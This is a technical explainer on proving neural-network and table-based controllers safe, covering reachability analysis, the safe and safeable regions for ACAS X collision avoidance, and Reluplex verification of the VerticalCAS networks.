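# Proving that a learned controller never enters an unsafe set: reachability, safeable regions and invariants

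## Safety of a controller in a feedback loop

Safety verification of a learned controller means proving that the machine it controls can never enter a state that the designers have declared unsafe. The machine may be a car that must not hit the one ahead, or an aircraft that must keep clear of another. The controller is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters tuned by training for a task. It has no written rules that a person could check by reading, so a proof has to analyze the function itself and the physics of the machine.

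### The closed loop

Engineers call the physical system the *plant*. Its *state*, x, is the list of numbers that the equations of motion use to describe it at one moment. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use adaptive cruise control as their running example. One car follows another in a single lane, and the state consists of the gap between them and their relative speed. The *controller*, π, reads the state and picks an action, here an acceleration. It does this once every *control period*, a fixed length of time, and holds the action constant in between. Engineers call this *zero-order hold*, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses it for continuous-time systems.

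One period of the combined system then looks like this:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), d(k))

Here k counts control periods, and f gives the plant's state one period later. The disturbance d(k) covers whatever affects the plant but is beyond the controller's control, such as a gust of wind or the driver in front. The analyst fixes a bounded set D of permitted disturbances and assigns them no probabilities, so a proof must hold for every sequence of disturbances drawn from D. Maler (2014), in the tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, counts this worst-case treatment among the differences between verification and traditional control theory.

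Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*. The controller's action changes the next state, and the next state is the controller's next input, so the consequences of each decision come back to it. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, work with a common special case, in which the next state is the present one plus a rate of change multiplied by the time step δ:

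x(k+1) = x(k) + (F(x(k)) + B π(x(k)) + d(k)) δ

F describes how the plant would move on its own, and the matrix B how the controller's output pushes on it.

Defining safety requires three more terms. The *initial set* I holds the states from which the system may start, the *unsafe set* U holds the states it must never enter, and the *horizon* is the number of steps N that the guarantee covers, which may be infinite. The system is safe if the state stays out of U throughout the horizon for every start in I and every sequence of disturbances from D. A short horizon can make a true guarantee nearly useless. Teuber and colleagues point out that the time-bounded guarantees of closed-loop tools typically cover only seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip, however long it is. Akinwande and colleagues also require every trajectory to reach a goal, which is a separate requirement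 because a system can be safe without ever reaching one.

### Reachable sets and what they can prove

The *reachable set* R(k) contains every state that the closed loop can be in after k steps, from any permitted start and under any permitted disturbances. It follows from the formula above, with sets in place of single states:

R(0) = I

R(k+1) = { f(x, π(x), d) : x in R(k), d in D }

The system is safe up to the horizon N exactly when none of the sets R(0), …, R(N) intersects U. For an unbounded horizon, Maler's rule is to stop the computation once a step yields only states that earlier steps already produced, since later steps cannot then add new ones. The computation is not guaranteed to reach such a step.

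Almost nobody can compute R(k) exactly. It usually contains infinitely many states, and a neural network can turn a simple shape such as a box into a set with dents and separate pieces. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) states that the exact computation is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a network in the loop. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set with a manageable shape that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones, called the *excess*.

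Excess can arise when a tool loses the relation between state variables. Suppose the following car is 10 to 20 metres behind, and its controller has so far kept the closing speed, in metres per second, at half the gap in metres. If the speed stays constant for one second, a gap of 10 metres shrinks to 5 and a gap of 20 shrinks to 10, so the true range of the next gap is 5 to 10 metres. A tool that stores the state as a box records only "gap between 10 and 20, closing speed between 5 and 10", without the fact that the speed is half the gap. The box therefore includes a car 10 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second, and its range for the next gap is 0 to 15 metres. This range touches the unsafe set, because a gap of zero is a crash, although the real car stays at least 5 metres away during that second.

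An over-approximation can therefore prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the larger set does not overlap U, neither does the reachable set inside it, and the system is safe. If the larger set does overlap U, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states that the system cannot reach. The apparent route to a crash in the example is a *spurious counterexample* because it begins in a state that the closed loop can never occupy. Excess from one step also carries into the next, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) identifies rapidly compounding error as a weakness of the early tools for networks in closed loop.

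An analysis can prove the system safe, find a real trajectory into U that shows it is unsafe, or leave the question undecided. Anyone can check such a trajectory by replaying it in the equations. A method is *sound* if its verdict of "safe" is always right, and *complete* if it eventually answers "safe" for every safe system. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete. A sound method that fails to prove some safe systems safe is *conservative*.

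A verifier for a network on its own, without a plant, can be both sound and complete. Fast bounds on the output are sound but may be too loose to settle a question, as Akinwande and colleagues explain. The leading verifiers recover completeness by branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one until every piece passes or one yields a counterexample. This can take a long time. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved their algorithm sound and complete for networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), but in tests of ten properties of aircraft networks it timed out on one property and, for another, on four of the 45 networks. Their program also used floating-point arithmetic, so the soundness proof does not fully cover the software. Verification is harder with a plant in the loop. Most verification questions about systems that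 mix continuous motion with discrete switching are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case, so verifiers usually keep soundness and give up completeness.

### Two aircraft and a table of scores

The aircraft that carries the collision avoidance system is the *ownship*, and the other aircraft is the *intruder*. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) occurs when they are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and those states make up the unsafe set. The system gives the pilot an *advisory*. In a system that avoids collisions by turning, the advisory is one of five: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

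ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, takes its advisories from a table with a score for each advisory in each of millions of encounter states. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out how such a table comes about. The designers describe an encounter by states s, advisories a, a probability T(s′ | s, a) that advisory a leads from s to s′, and a reward r(s, a). They start with every score Q(s, a) at zero and apply one update over and over:

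Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next advisories a′. The factor γ makes the scores converge. This method is *dynamic programming*, in which the score of an advisory includes the value of the best decisions that can follow it. In each state the system then issues the advisory with the highest score. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions, needless alerts and reversals of direction, so the table balances a small probability of collision against nuisance to the pilot. Being optimal for this trade-off does not guarantee that the table is safe in the worst case.

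For ACAS Xu, the member of the family for unmanned aircraft, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version reduced to 120 million grid points over seven state variables. With five scores at each point, it still took more than 2 GB, while older avionics hardware required less than about 120 MB. They trained a network to reproduce the scores using only 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandfold reduction. Because a small error in a score matters only if it changes the ranking, they penalised errors more heavily during training if they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The network still disagreed with the table about the best advisory in 2 percent of grid states. It was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, so they replaced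 it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

Verification papers often use "ACAS Xu" for several different things. The table below distinguishes them, with figures from Julian and colleagues, Katz and colleagues, and Julian and Kochenderfer.

| | ACAS X tables | Prototype ACAS Xu networks | VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
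| What they are | Decision logic of a real family of systems | An experiment in replacing the ACAS Xu turn table | Open-source research systems inspired by early ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu |
| Advisories | Climb or descend (Xa), turn (Xu table) | Turn | Climb or descend (VerticalCAS), turn (HorizontalCAS) |
| Networks | None | 45 | 9 and 40 |
| Storage | Over 2 GB (Xu, after thinning) | Under 3 MB | 103 KB, from 1.22 GB; 442 KB, from 40.6 MB |
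| Speeds in turn encounters | Ranges for both aircraft | Ownship 100–1,200 ft/s, intruder 0–1,200 ft/s | Fixed: ownship 200 ft/s, intruder 185 ft/s |

Julian and Kochenderfer built the two research systems, which they call "notional examples", because parts of ACAS X were still under development in 2019 and not public. A safety proof for HorizontalCAS, with its two fixed speeds, does not apply to the prototype networks, and a collision that those networks cause is not evidence of a fault in the ACAS Xu tables.

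The early evidence for the prototype networks came from simulation. Julian and colleagues ran the final set through 10 million random encounters and measured a probability of near mid-air collision of 1.45 in 10,000, slightly below the table's 1.47. This figure is an estimate for one assumed mix of encounters and sensor noise. Each run follows one start and one sequence of disturbances, and Maler notes that there are uncountably many possible disturbances. Between two starts that both end safely, there may be a third at which the network switches to a different advisory, and no number of collision-free runs can rule this out. Simulation can therefore show that a system is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Bak and Tran (2022) also observe, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, that when the simulation includes noisy sensors, one cannot tell whether the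 noise or the system itself caused a collision.

### One correct decision and safety over time

Verification tools for neural networks determine whether a network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given region. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes the results as guarantees at a single instant, which need a model of the dynamics before they can be used to assess performance over time. Such statements are usually called *open-loop properties* because they do not involve the plant. Katz and colleagues posed one, φ3, which in effect requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is dead ahead and coming towards the ownship. They proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it.

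The precise version of φ3 covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with the ownship flying at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more, so the two close at about 1,940 ft/s or more. Even from 1,800 ft, they are within 500 ft after two thirds of a second, which is less than one control period. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the ownship sideways by about 12 ft in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision happens even though the network provably gives the right answer for every input in the region.

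Checking more properties of this kind would not by itself prove the closed loop safe. A network that advises left, then right, then left again satisfies "advise a turn" at every step, yet the ownship flies more or less straight on. Each property also covers only part of the state space. Another property in the same set requires a strong right turn when the intruder is close and approaching from the left, but it applies only to distances of 250 to 400 ft and to a single network. An encounter also passes through states that no property covers, where the network may advise anything. Julian and Kochenderfer regard these properties as "only sanity checks", and closed-loop analysis supports that view. Bak and Tran analysed the same 45 networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found near mid-air collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys at once and an intruder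 that flies straight.

Facts about single evaluations can still help prove safety over time. Teuber and colleagues derive a condition on each decision from a proof about the plant. If a network meets that condition throughout the right region of states, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time. An open-loop tool can check the condition. Unlike φ3, this condition already reflects the plant's future, because it excludes every action after which no later action could prevent the crash.

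## Safe regions and safeable regions

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) derives two conditions for the version of ACAS X that issues climb and descend advisories. Each condition applies to a single decision but also takes account of what may follow it, and describes a region of encounter states for one advisory.

The *safe region* of an advisory contains the states from which no near mid-air collision can happen if the pilot keeps following that advisory, in any way it allows. The *safeable region* contains the safe region and also the states where the advisory is not safe on its own but later advisories can still make it safe.

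A state can be inside the region for "climb" but outside the region for "descend". The regions depend on how the aircraft move and what each advisory allows, but not on how the system selects an advisory. Engineers can therefore use the regions to test any version of the ACAS X tables, or a neural network that replaces them.

### The lowest path that complies

In the model, the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed r_v, and the intruder's vertical speed is constant. The horizontal distance between the aircraft is r, the intruder's height above the ownship is h, and the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder is v. The unsafe set is a flat cylinder around the ownship, called the *puck*, with radius r_p = 500 ft and half-height h_p = 100 ft.

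Jeannin and colleagues describe an advisory by a direction, up or down, and a target vertical speed v_lo. For "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the direction is up and v_lo is 25 ft/s. For "do not climb", the direction is down and v_lo is zero. The pilot complies by keeping the vertical speed within the advised range or by accelerating towards it at a_lo or more. The ACAS X designers assume g/4, about 8 ft/s², for a first advisory and g/3 for one that strengthens it.

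Infinitely many flight paths comply with a climb advisory, but none of them is lower than the path of a pilot who does the bare minimum. This pilot accelerates at exactly a_lo until the climb rate reaches v_lo and then holds that rate. Jeannin and colleagues call this path the *nominal trajectory*. Its height above the starting point after t seconds is

h_n(t) = v t + a_lo t² / 2, while t < (v_lo − v) / a_lo

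h_n(t) = v_lo t − (v_lo − v)² / (2 a_lo), from then on

The first line gives a parabola and the second a straight line. The subtracted term is how much lower the ownship ends up than an aircraft that climbs at v_lo from the start, because the ownship needs time to accelerate. If the ownship already climbs faster than v_lo, the lowest compliant path is v_lo t.

The ownship also moves a distance r_v t towards the intruder. The state is in the safe region if the intruder stays either outside the puck's width or below its lower face:

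for all t ≥ 0: |r − r_v t| > r_p or h < h_n(t) − h_p

Checking the nominal trajectory is enough because every other compliant path is at least as high, so an intruder that passes under the puck on the nominal trajectory also passes under it on the others. For descend advisories, every other compliant path is at least as low, so the same argument applies to an intruder that passes over the puck.

Suppose both aircraft fly level and head-on, 4,500 ft apart, and close at 400 ft/s. After 10 seconds they are 500 ft apart horizontally, and they remain within 500 ft until 12.5 seconds. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot reacts at once. The ownship needs 3.1 seconds to reach 25 ft/s, so it climbs 39 ft less than if it had climbed at that rate from the start. After 10 seconds it has therefore climbed at least 250 − 39 = 211 ft, and the lower face of the puck is 111 ft above the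 ownship's starting height. An intruder 50 ft above that starting height passes below the puck, so the state is in the safe region. If the intruder is 300 ft above the starting height, the state is outside the safe region, because a pilot who complies minimally is only 89 ft below the intruder when the horizontal overlap begins.

Pilots take time to react, and the result is sensitive to this delay. The ACAS X designers allow 5 seconds for a first advisory. During the delay, the model lets the ownship accelerate vertically at up to a_d in either direction. The lowest path therefore starts with a downward acceleration, and the nominal trajectory begins from the aircraft's state at the end of the delay. With a delay of 5 seconds and a_d = g/2, the lowest path in the example is about 503 ft below the starting height after 10 seconds, instead of 211 ft above it. Even if the ownship stays level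 during the delay, it climbs only 86 ft in those 10 seconds, and an intruder 50 ft above the start is no longer in the safe region.

The delay also lets the model handle "clear of conflict". The system may stay silent only if some advisory would still be safe after a longer delay, equal to the pilot's reaction time plus the time until the system can next issue an advisory.

The encounter need not be head-on either. Seen from the ownship, an intruder with constant relative velocity moves along a straight line that passes the ownship at some horizontal distance n. Only the slice of the puck along this line matters, so the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a puck of radius √(r_p² − n²). A line that passes 300 ft to one side gives a radius of 400 ft, and if n exceeds 500 ft the aircraft never overlap horizontally.

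### Two formulas for one region

The condition above contains the words "for all t", so a computer cannot check it by simply inserting the numbers for one state. Jeannin and colleagues call it the *implicit formulation*. They also derived an *explicit formulation* without such quantifiers, by working out which edge or corner of the moving puck traces the boundary of the region at each horizontal distance. At long range it is the leading lower corner, and for a climb advisory the condition becomes

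h < (v_lo / r_v)(r − r_p) − (v_lo − v)² / (2 a_lo) − h_p

In the example, this gives 250 − 39 − 100 = 111 ft, as before. Other cases cover shorter distances, where the corner is still on the parabola.

They proved the results in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The model is a loop that may repeat any number of times. In each pass, the system keeps its current advisory or replaces it with any other whose safe region contains the present state, the pilot chooses any acceleration, and the aircraft move for any length of time during which the pilot complies. According to their theorem, if the encounter starts in the safe region of the current advisory, no run of this loop contains a near mid-air collision. The guarantee has no time limit and holds for every compliant response, including one in which the pilot keeps changing the acceleration.

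A separate machine-checked lemma proves the two formulations equivalent, so the safety proof for the implicit one also covers the explicit one. The team first tried to prove the explicit version safe directly and found it much harder. In principle, an algorithm could derive the explicit formula from the implicit one, but this would take too long with current methods. The proofs also rely on Mathematica for arithmetic, so trusting the result requires trusting Mathematica.

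*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) gives a general method for this kind of step. If every behaviour of a changed model is also a behaviour of the original, a safety proof for the original carries over, and the prover need only examine the change. Prebet and Platzer apply the method to the two ACAS X formulations. *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs* (Adler and Jeannin) extends the approach from climbs to turns, for unmanned aircraft that stay at one altitude.

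### From safe to safeable

The ACAS X engineers found the safe regions too restrictive when Jeannin and colleagues showed them the results. ACAS X often begins with "clear of conflict" or a mild advisory such as "do not climb", to avoid disturbing the pilot, and issues a stronger advisory only if the danger persists. It usually has time to do this early in an encounter. A test that requires the first advisory to be safe forever therefore rejects many decisions that the engineers considered sound.

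The safeable region has to allow for a change of advisory, which may reverse the direction of flight. The lowest path is not enough for this, because an ownship that has climbed steeply is in the worst position to start descending. The model therefore adds upper limits on the acceleration and climb rate, typically a_up = g/2 and v_up = 10,000 ft/min. These limits give a highest compliant path, which also consists of a parabola and a straight line. If the pilot is already climbing faster than v_up when the advisory comes, the model assumes only that the pilot does not accelerate upwards.

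The intruder is now safe if it stays below the puck on the lowest path or above the puck on the highest. In the example, the highest path is about 1,221 ft above the start when the horizontal overlap ends, so an intruder 1,400 ft above the start is clear of every compliant path. That intruder fails the one-sided condition because that condition doesn't limit how fast the ownship may climb.

Next, Jeannin and colleagues cut both paths off at a time ε, when a new advisory takes effect. This gives a region of *bounded-time safety*, which rules out a near mid-air collision up to ε but guarantees nothing afterwards. On its own this is a poor standard, because an aircraft can reach ε without a collision and be unable to avoid one a second later.

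The last step adds the missing future. For a climb advisory, a state passes the safeable test if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The intruder stays below the lowest path until ε, and from the lowest position and speed at ε, the strongest climb advisory is safe for good.
- The intruder stays above the highest path until ε, and from the highest position and speed at ε, the strongest descend advisory is safe for good.

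In both conditions, "below" and "above" include a margin for the puck, and the intruder may be at any height until the aircraft overlap horizontally. The first condition applies when the advisory is strengthened, and the second when it is reversed.

In the earlier example, the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and the climb advisory is not safe. With ε set to 1 second, if the pilot climbs as hard as the model permits, at g/2, the ownship is 8 ft above its starting height after that second and rising at 16 ft/s. A reversal then requires a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, with an acceleration of at least g/3. At g/3, the ownship takes 3.8 seconds to go from climbing at 16 ft/s to descending at 25 ft/s. Ten seconds into the encounter, it is about 138 ft below its starting height and 438 ft below the intruder. Every other permitted path is lower, so the state is safeable.

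Strengthening the climb would not have worked. From the lowest path, the strongest ACAS X advisory, a climb at 2,500 ft/min, guarantees a height of only 326 ft when the overlap begins, which is 26 ft above the intruder. The published formulas use a single value of a_lo for the first advisory and its successor. If that value is g/4, the reversal still takes the ownship 112 ft below where it started.

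By Theorem 5 of the 2016 paper, no near mid-air collision ever occurs if every advisory passes the safeable test when the system issues it. In the model, the system must issue a new advisory, or renew the old one, at least every ε seconds. KeYmaera X checked the proof and the equivalence of an explicit formula.

The theorem does not prove that an advisory that passes the test will always be available at time ε. If none were available, the model's run would stop there, but a real aircraft would keep flying. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only the runs that exist. Jeannin and colleagues argue that such an advisory is always available because the test already requires an extreme advisory to work from the worst position at ε, but they state that they had not proved this formally.

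### Safe states that fail the test

The proofs establish that the conditions are sufficient for safety, but the conditions are not necessary, so the test is sound but conservative.

The safe condition for a climb advisory can reject a safe state at the edge of the puck. Suppose that two aircraft are flying apart, exactly 500 ft from each other horizontally, with the intruder well above the ownship. A near mid-air collision would require the ownship to rise at infinite speed. The condition still rejects this state because, at the first instant, the intruder is neither outside the puck's width nor below the puck.

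A more important gap is that the safeable test requires a single second advisory, either the strongest climb or the strongest descent, to work for every path the pilot may fly until ε. But ACAS X issues the second advisory later, after it has detected which path the pilot has taken.

In the example with the intruder at 300 ft, this matters if the second advisory takes effect only after 3.5 seconds:

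| Path flown until 3.5 s | Ownship at 3.5 s | Follow-up in the test, height at 10 s | Better choice, height at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 49 ft up, climbing at 25 ft/s | Strongest climb: 307 ft | Strongest descent: 15 ft below the start |
| Highest | 99 ft up, climbing at 56 ft/s | Strongest descent: 238 ft | Maintain the climb: 465 ft |

The follow-ups in the test leave the ownship 7 ft above the intruder or 62 ft below it, so both conditions fail and the state is outside the region. With the better choices, the ownship clears the intruder by at least 165 ft. For every path in between, at least one of these choices also works. If the current climb rate would carry the ownship above 400 ft by the time of the overlap, maintaining that rate is enough. Otherwise, the strongest descent keeps it below about 174 ft. ACAS X could therefore resolve this encounter, although the test classifies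 the climb advisory as not safeable.

The safeable region is defined in words as all states from which later advisories can still ensure safety, but the formula describes only part of that region. Computing the largest set from which safety can be kept is a separate problem, usually solved with backward reachable sets.

### Comparing the ACAS X tables with the regions

The explicit formulas made it possible to test the real system's decisions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared version 12 of the ACAS X tables with the safe region in 4,461,600 head-on states with no earlier advisory. About 1 percent of the states (44,306) failed the condition. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help, and in the other 32,782, a different advisory would have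 been safe.

For version 13, Jeannin and colleagues examined all of the approximately 648 billion states for which the tables store scores. Each state combines seven variables, such as range, relative altitude and previous advisory. The team tried 16 settings for the pilot's behaviour, combining four pairs of delays with four levels of vertical acceleration. The delays ranged from none to 5 seconds for the first response and 7 seconds for the second. The computation took about 8 days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

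A state was a *counterexample* if the advisory from the tables failed the condition while another available advisory passed it. States in which no advisory passed were counted separately. The ranges below are across the 16 settings.

| | Safe condition | Safeable condition |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | Only those with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory | All 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
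| States in which no advisory passes | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The size of the first group of states is uncertain. Jeannin and colleagues put it at about 196 billion, but "clear of conflict" should be one of 33 values of the previous advisory, which would leave about 20 billion states. That cannot be right either, because the two counts add up to roughly 26 billion. A failure rate for the safe condition would therefore mean little. For the safeable condition, the counterexamples make up between 0.005 and 0.14 percent of all states.

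Although the safeable test covered more states, it produced far fewer counterexamples. This agrees with the engineers' account of the safe regions, and with tests in which the full system resolved many of the counterexamples from the safe-region test by issuing later advisories. If the pilot hardly accelerates before complying, a longer delay reduces the number of safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million. With a longer delay, no advisory passes in more of the states, and those states are left out of the count, so the drop does not mean that slow pilots are safer. If the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2 during the delay, the number rises to 899 million for the longest delays.

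Some counterexamples exposed odd decisions. In one, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder that is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min, with 20 seconds until they meet. If neither changes course, the ownship passes about 560 ft above the intruder. The tables give the advisory "do not climb". An ownship that levels off at g/4 gains another 68 ft while the intruder descends 500 ft, so they pass 32 ft apart vertically. A later advisory could still prevent this. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and was changing it in the next revision.

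A safeable counterexample is more worrying because later advisories may be unable to prevent a near mid-air collision. In one case, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder, 300 ft above it, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. They close horizontally at only 90 ft/s, so they stay within collision range for about 7 seconds. The tables advise the pilot to maintain the descent. With the assumed delays of 5 and 7 seconds, neither a reversal nor the strongest descent, which is only 500 ft/min faster than the current one, is then certain to prevent the collision. A first advisory of "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min" would have passed the test.

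*Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) reports that this work found hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions that ordinary simulation and testing had missed. The proofs don't show that all of these are unsafe, because a state that fails a sufficient condition for safety may still be safe. The counterexamples are best treated as candidates for closer inspection, and the team used them this way, turning them into short encounters for stress tests of the full system.

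The comparison was also a test, not a verification, as Jeannin and colleagues point out. Although the proofs cover the regions, the comparison checked the tables only at their grid points. In flight, the state almost always lies between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores, and this can change the best advisory. The comparison also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it left out the additional rules that the complete system applies to the scores.

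### An intruder that manoeuvres

All these results assume that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) partly removes this restriction by treating the encounter as a game. The ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder may then change its own vertical acceleration, up to a limit c, any number of times. The pilot does not know the intruder's acceleration, because ACAS X tracks only position and velocity. The proof has to cover the worst manoeuvre that a confused pilot might make, even if the intruder is not hostile.

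The ownship can compensate in advance for whatever the intruder does by accelerating towards the target at a_lo + c instead of a_lo. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then always at least a_lo. Since the formulas use only relative height and relative climb rate, the safe region does not change. But the ownship must be able to accelerate at a_lo + c, which is 3g/8 if a_lo is g/4 and c is g/8.

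The target climb rate is now also relative to the intruder's, which can make the strategy demanding. If the intruder in the worked example accelerates upwards at g/8 for 10 seconds, an ownship that keeps climbing 1,500 ft/min faster than the intruder reaches about 3,900 ft/min. The strongest ACAS X advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min.

Cleaveland and colleagues also closed the gap in the earlier safeable theorem. Their definition of the safeable region explicitly requires a follow-up advisory that is safe for good from the position and speed at ε. They proved in KeYmaera X that the ownship can then always avoid a near mid-air collision, whether or not the intruder manoeuvres vertically. The new definition also corrects an error in the printed formula for the height at ε. However, it allows the follow-up to have any target climb rate, whereas ACAS X can choose from only 16 advisories, so the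 real system may be unable to issue the follow-up that the proof relies on.

The guarantee for the pilot is also weaker, because the 2016 theorems cover every compliant response, while the game theorems establish only that a winning way of flying exists. A pilot who obeys the advisory in some other way may lose. The winning strategy in the safeable model also requires the ownship to detect the exact moment when its relative climb rate is about to leave the advised range and to change its acceleration then, but real sensors and pilots react more slowly.

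Horizontal manoeuvres were harder. Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, so it must stay clear of a nominal trajectory for each speed. They did this only for safe regions, not safeable ones, and their model does not allow the intruder to turn round and chase the ownship. The safeable proofs were already laborious, and the one for a straight-flying intruder took 3,402 steps, compared with 163 for the corresponding safe region.

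Kouskoulas and colleagues allow both aircraft to turn and accelerate, and used their method to evaluate version 15, the final version of ACAS X. They first determine when the aircraft could overlap horizontally, then calculate the range of altitudes that each could occupy at those times. If the ranges stay far enough apart, the encounter is safe. The team checked this reasoning in the proof assistant Coq. However, the analyst must fix a sequence of vertical manoeuvres for each aircraft in advance, with limits on speed and acceleration for each one, and the guarantee holds only if the pilots keep to it.

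## Checking a neural network against a safeable region

With safeable regions, a whole encounter can be proved safe by checking a condition on each advisory. For the ACAS X tables, a computer could check this condition at every stored state. A neural network gives an advisory at every point of a continuous space, so the check has to cover infinitely many inputs, which is what network verifiers are designed to do.

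### From one decision to a whole encounter

Call a state *safeable* if at least one of the advisories available in it is safeable. The argument for safety then has three premises:

- The encounter starts in a safeable state.
- In every safeable state, the network gives a safeable advisory.
- If the pilot follows a safeable advisory until the next decision, no near mid-air collision happens in the meantime, and the next state is safeable too.

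The conclusion follows by induction. At the first decision the state is safeable, so the network gives a safeable advisory, and the aircraft reach the next decision in a safeable state without a near mid-air collision. The same reasoning applies at every later decision, so no near mid-air collision ever occurs, however long the encounter lasts.

A network verifier can check only the premise about the network. The guarantee covers only encounters that also satisfy the premise about the start, so it does not apply if an intruder first appears so close that no advisory is safeable. In the comparison with version 13 of the ACAS X tables, no advisory was safeable in roughly 2 percent of the stored states.

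The induction from one decision to the next depends on how aircraft fly. Jeannin and colleagues argued only informally that another safeable advisory will always be available, and the later proof by Cleaveland and colleagues allows follow-up advisories with any target climb rate. VerticalCAS, by contrast, has nine advisories and allows only some sequences of them. For example, it cannot go straight from an ordinary climb at 1,500 ft/min to a climb at 2,500 ft/min. The induction fails if a safeable region relies on a follow-up that the system is not allowed to issue at that moment.

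### VerticalCAS, slice by slice

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tested the premise about the network for VerticalCAS in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 rectified linear units. For each network and each advisory it may give, the solver Reluplex searched for the same kind of counterexample as in the ACAS X tables, a state in which the network scores that advisory highest although that advisory is unsafeable and another is safeable.

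The formulas for the regions use the range r and the closing speed r_v, but the networks receive neither. Apart from the relative height and the two climb rates, their only input is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

τ = (r − r_p) / r_v

This determines when the horizontal overlap begins but not how long it lasts, which is 2r_p / r_v in a head-on encounter. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, a closing speed near zero, in which the overlap never ends.

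This assumption can cause a safe advisory to be classified as unsafe. Suppose the overlap is just beginning, the ownship is descending at 40 ft/s, and a level intruder is 150 ft below it. The system advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min. If the aircraft close at 1,000 ft/s, the overlap lasts one second, during which the ownship sinks 36 ft and stays 114 ft above the intruder. If they close very slowly, the ownship sinks 99 ft before it starts to climb and comes within 51 ft of the intruder. The network receives the same inputs in both encounters, so the worst-case region has to reject the advisory in both.

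Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the boundaries of the regions contain parabolas that change with the climb rate. Julian and colleagues divided the ownship's climb rate, from −100 to 100 ft/s, into 100 ranges and computed each region for the worst rate in its range. Each range is 2 ft/s wide. For an aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory of 1,500 ft/min, reducing the starting rate by that much lowers the lowest compliant path by 6 or 7 ft. They then replaced the parabolas with straight segments, placed so that the unsafeable region could only grow. Finally, they cut the region into slices, each bounded by two values of τ and two straight lines for the height, and gave each slice to Reluplex as a separate query. The paper describes no similar ranges for the intruder's climb rate, and in its example encounter the intruder flies level.

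The table behind the VerticalCAS networks tends to give "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent and unavoidable. The system therefore uses the advisory for τ = 6 seconds whenever less than 6 seconds remain, and the queries reproduced this rule.

With a new advisory every second and no pilot delay, the method produced 42,032 queries. Reluplex checked them in 11 hours on nine threads and found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4 percent of the queries (the paper prints 9.14 percent). The premise about the network is therefore false for regions computed this way, so the induction gives no guarantee for VerticalCAS.

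The network gave "clear of conflict" in 2,605 of the counterexamples, about two thirds of them. Julian and colleagues plot one in which a collision is imminent and the network still gives no alert. They suggest using such cases to refine both the network and the policy table it was trained on. The check alone does not show whether a mistake came from the table or from the network's approximation of it.

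The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of danger, because Reluplex stops at the first one it finds in a slice. In the main run, the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" had 456 counterexamples. In a further study with much smaller slices, it had about 16,600.

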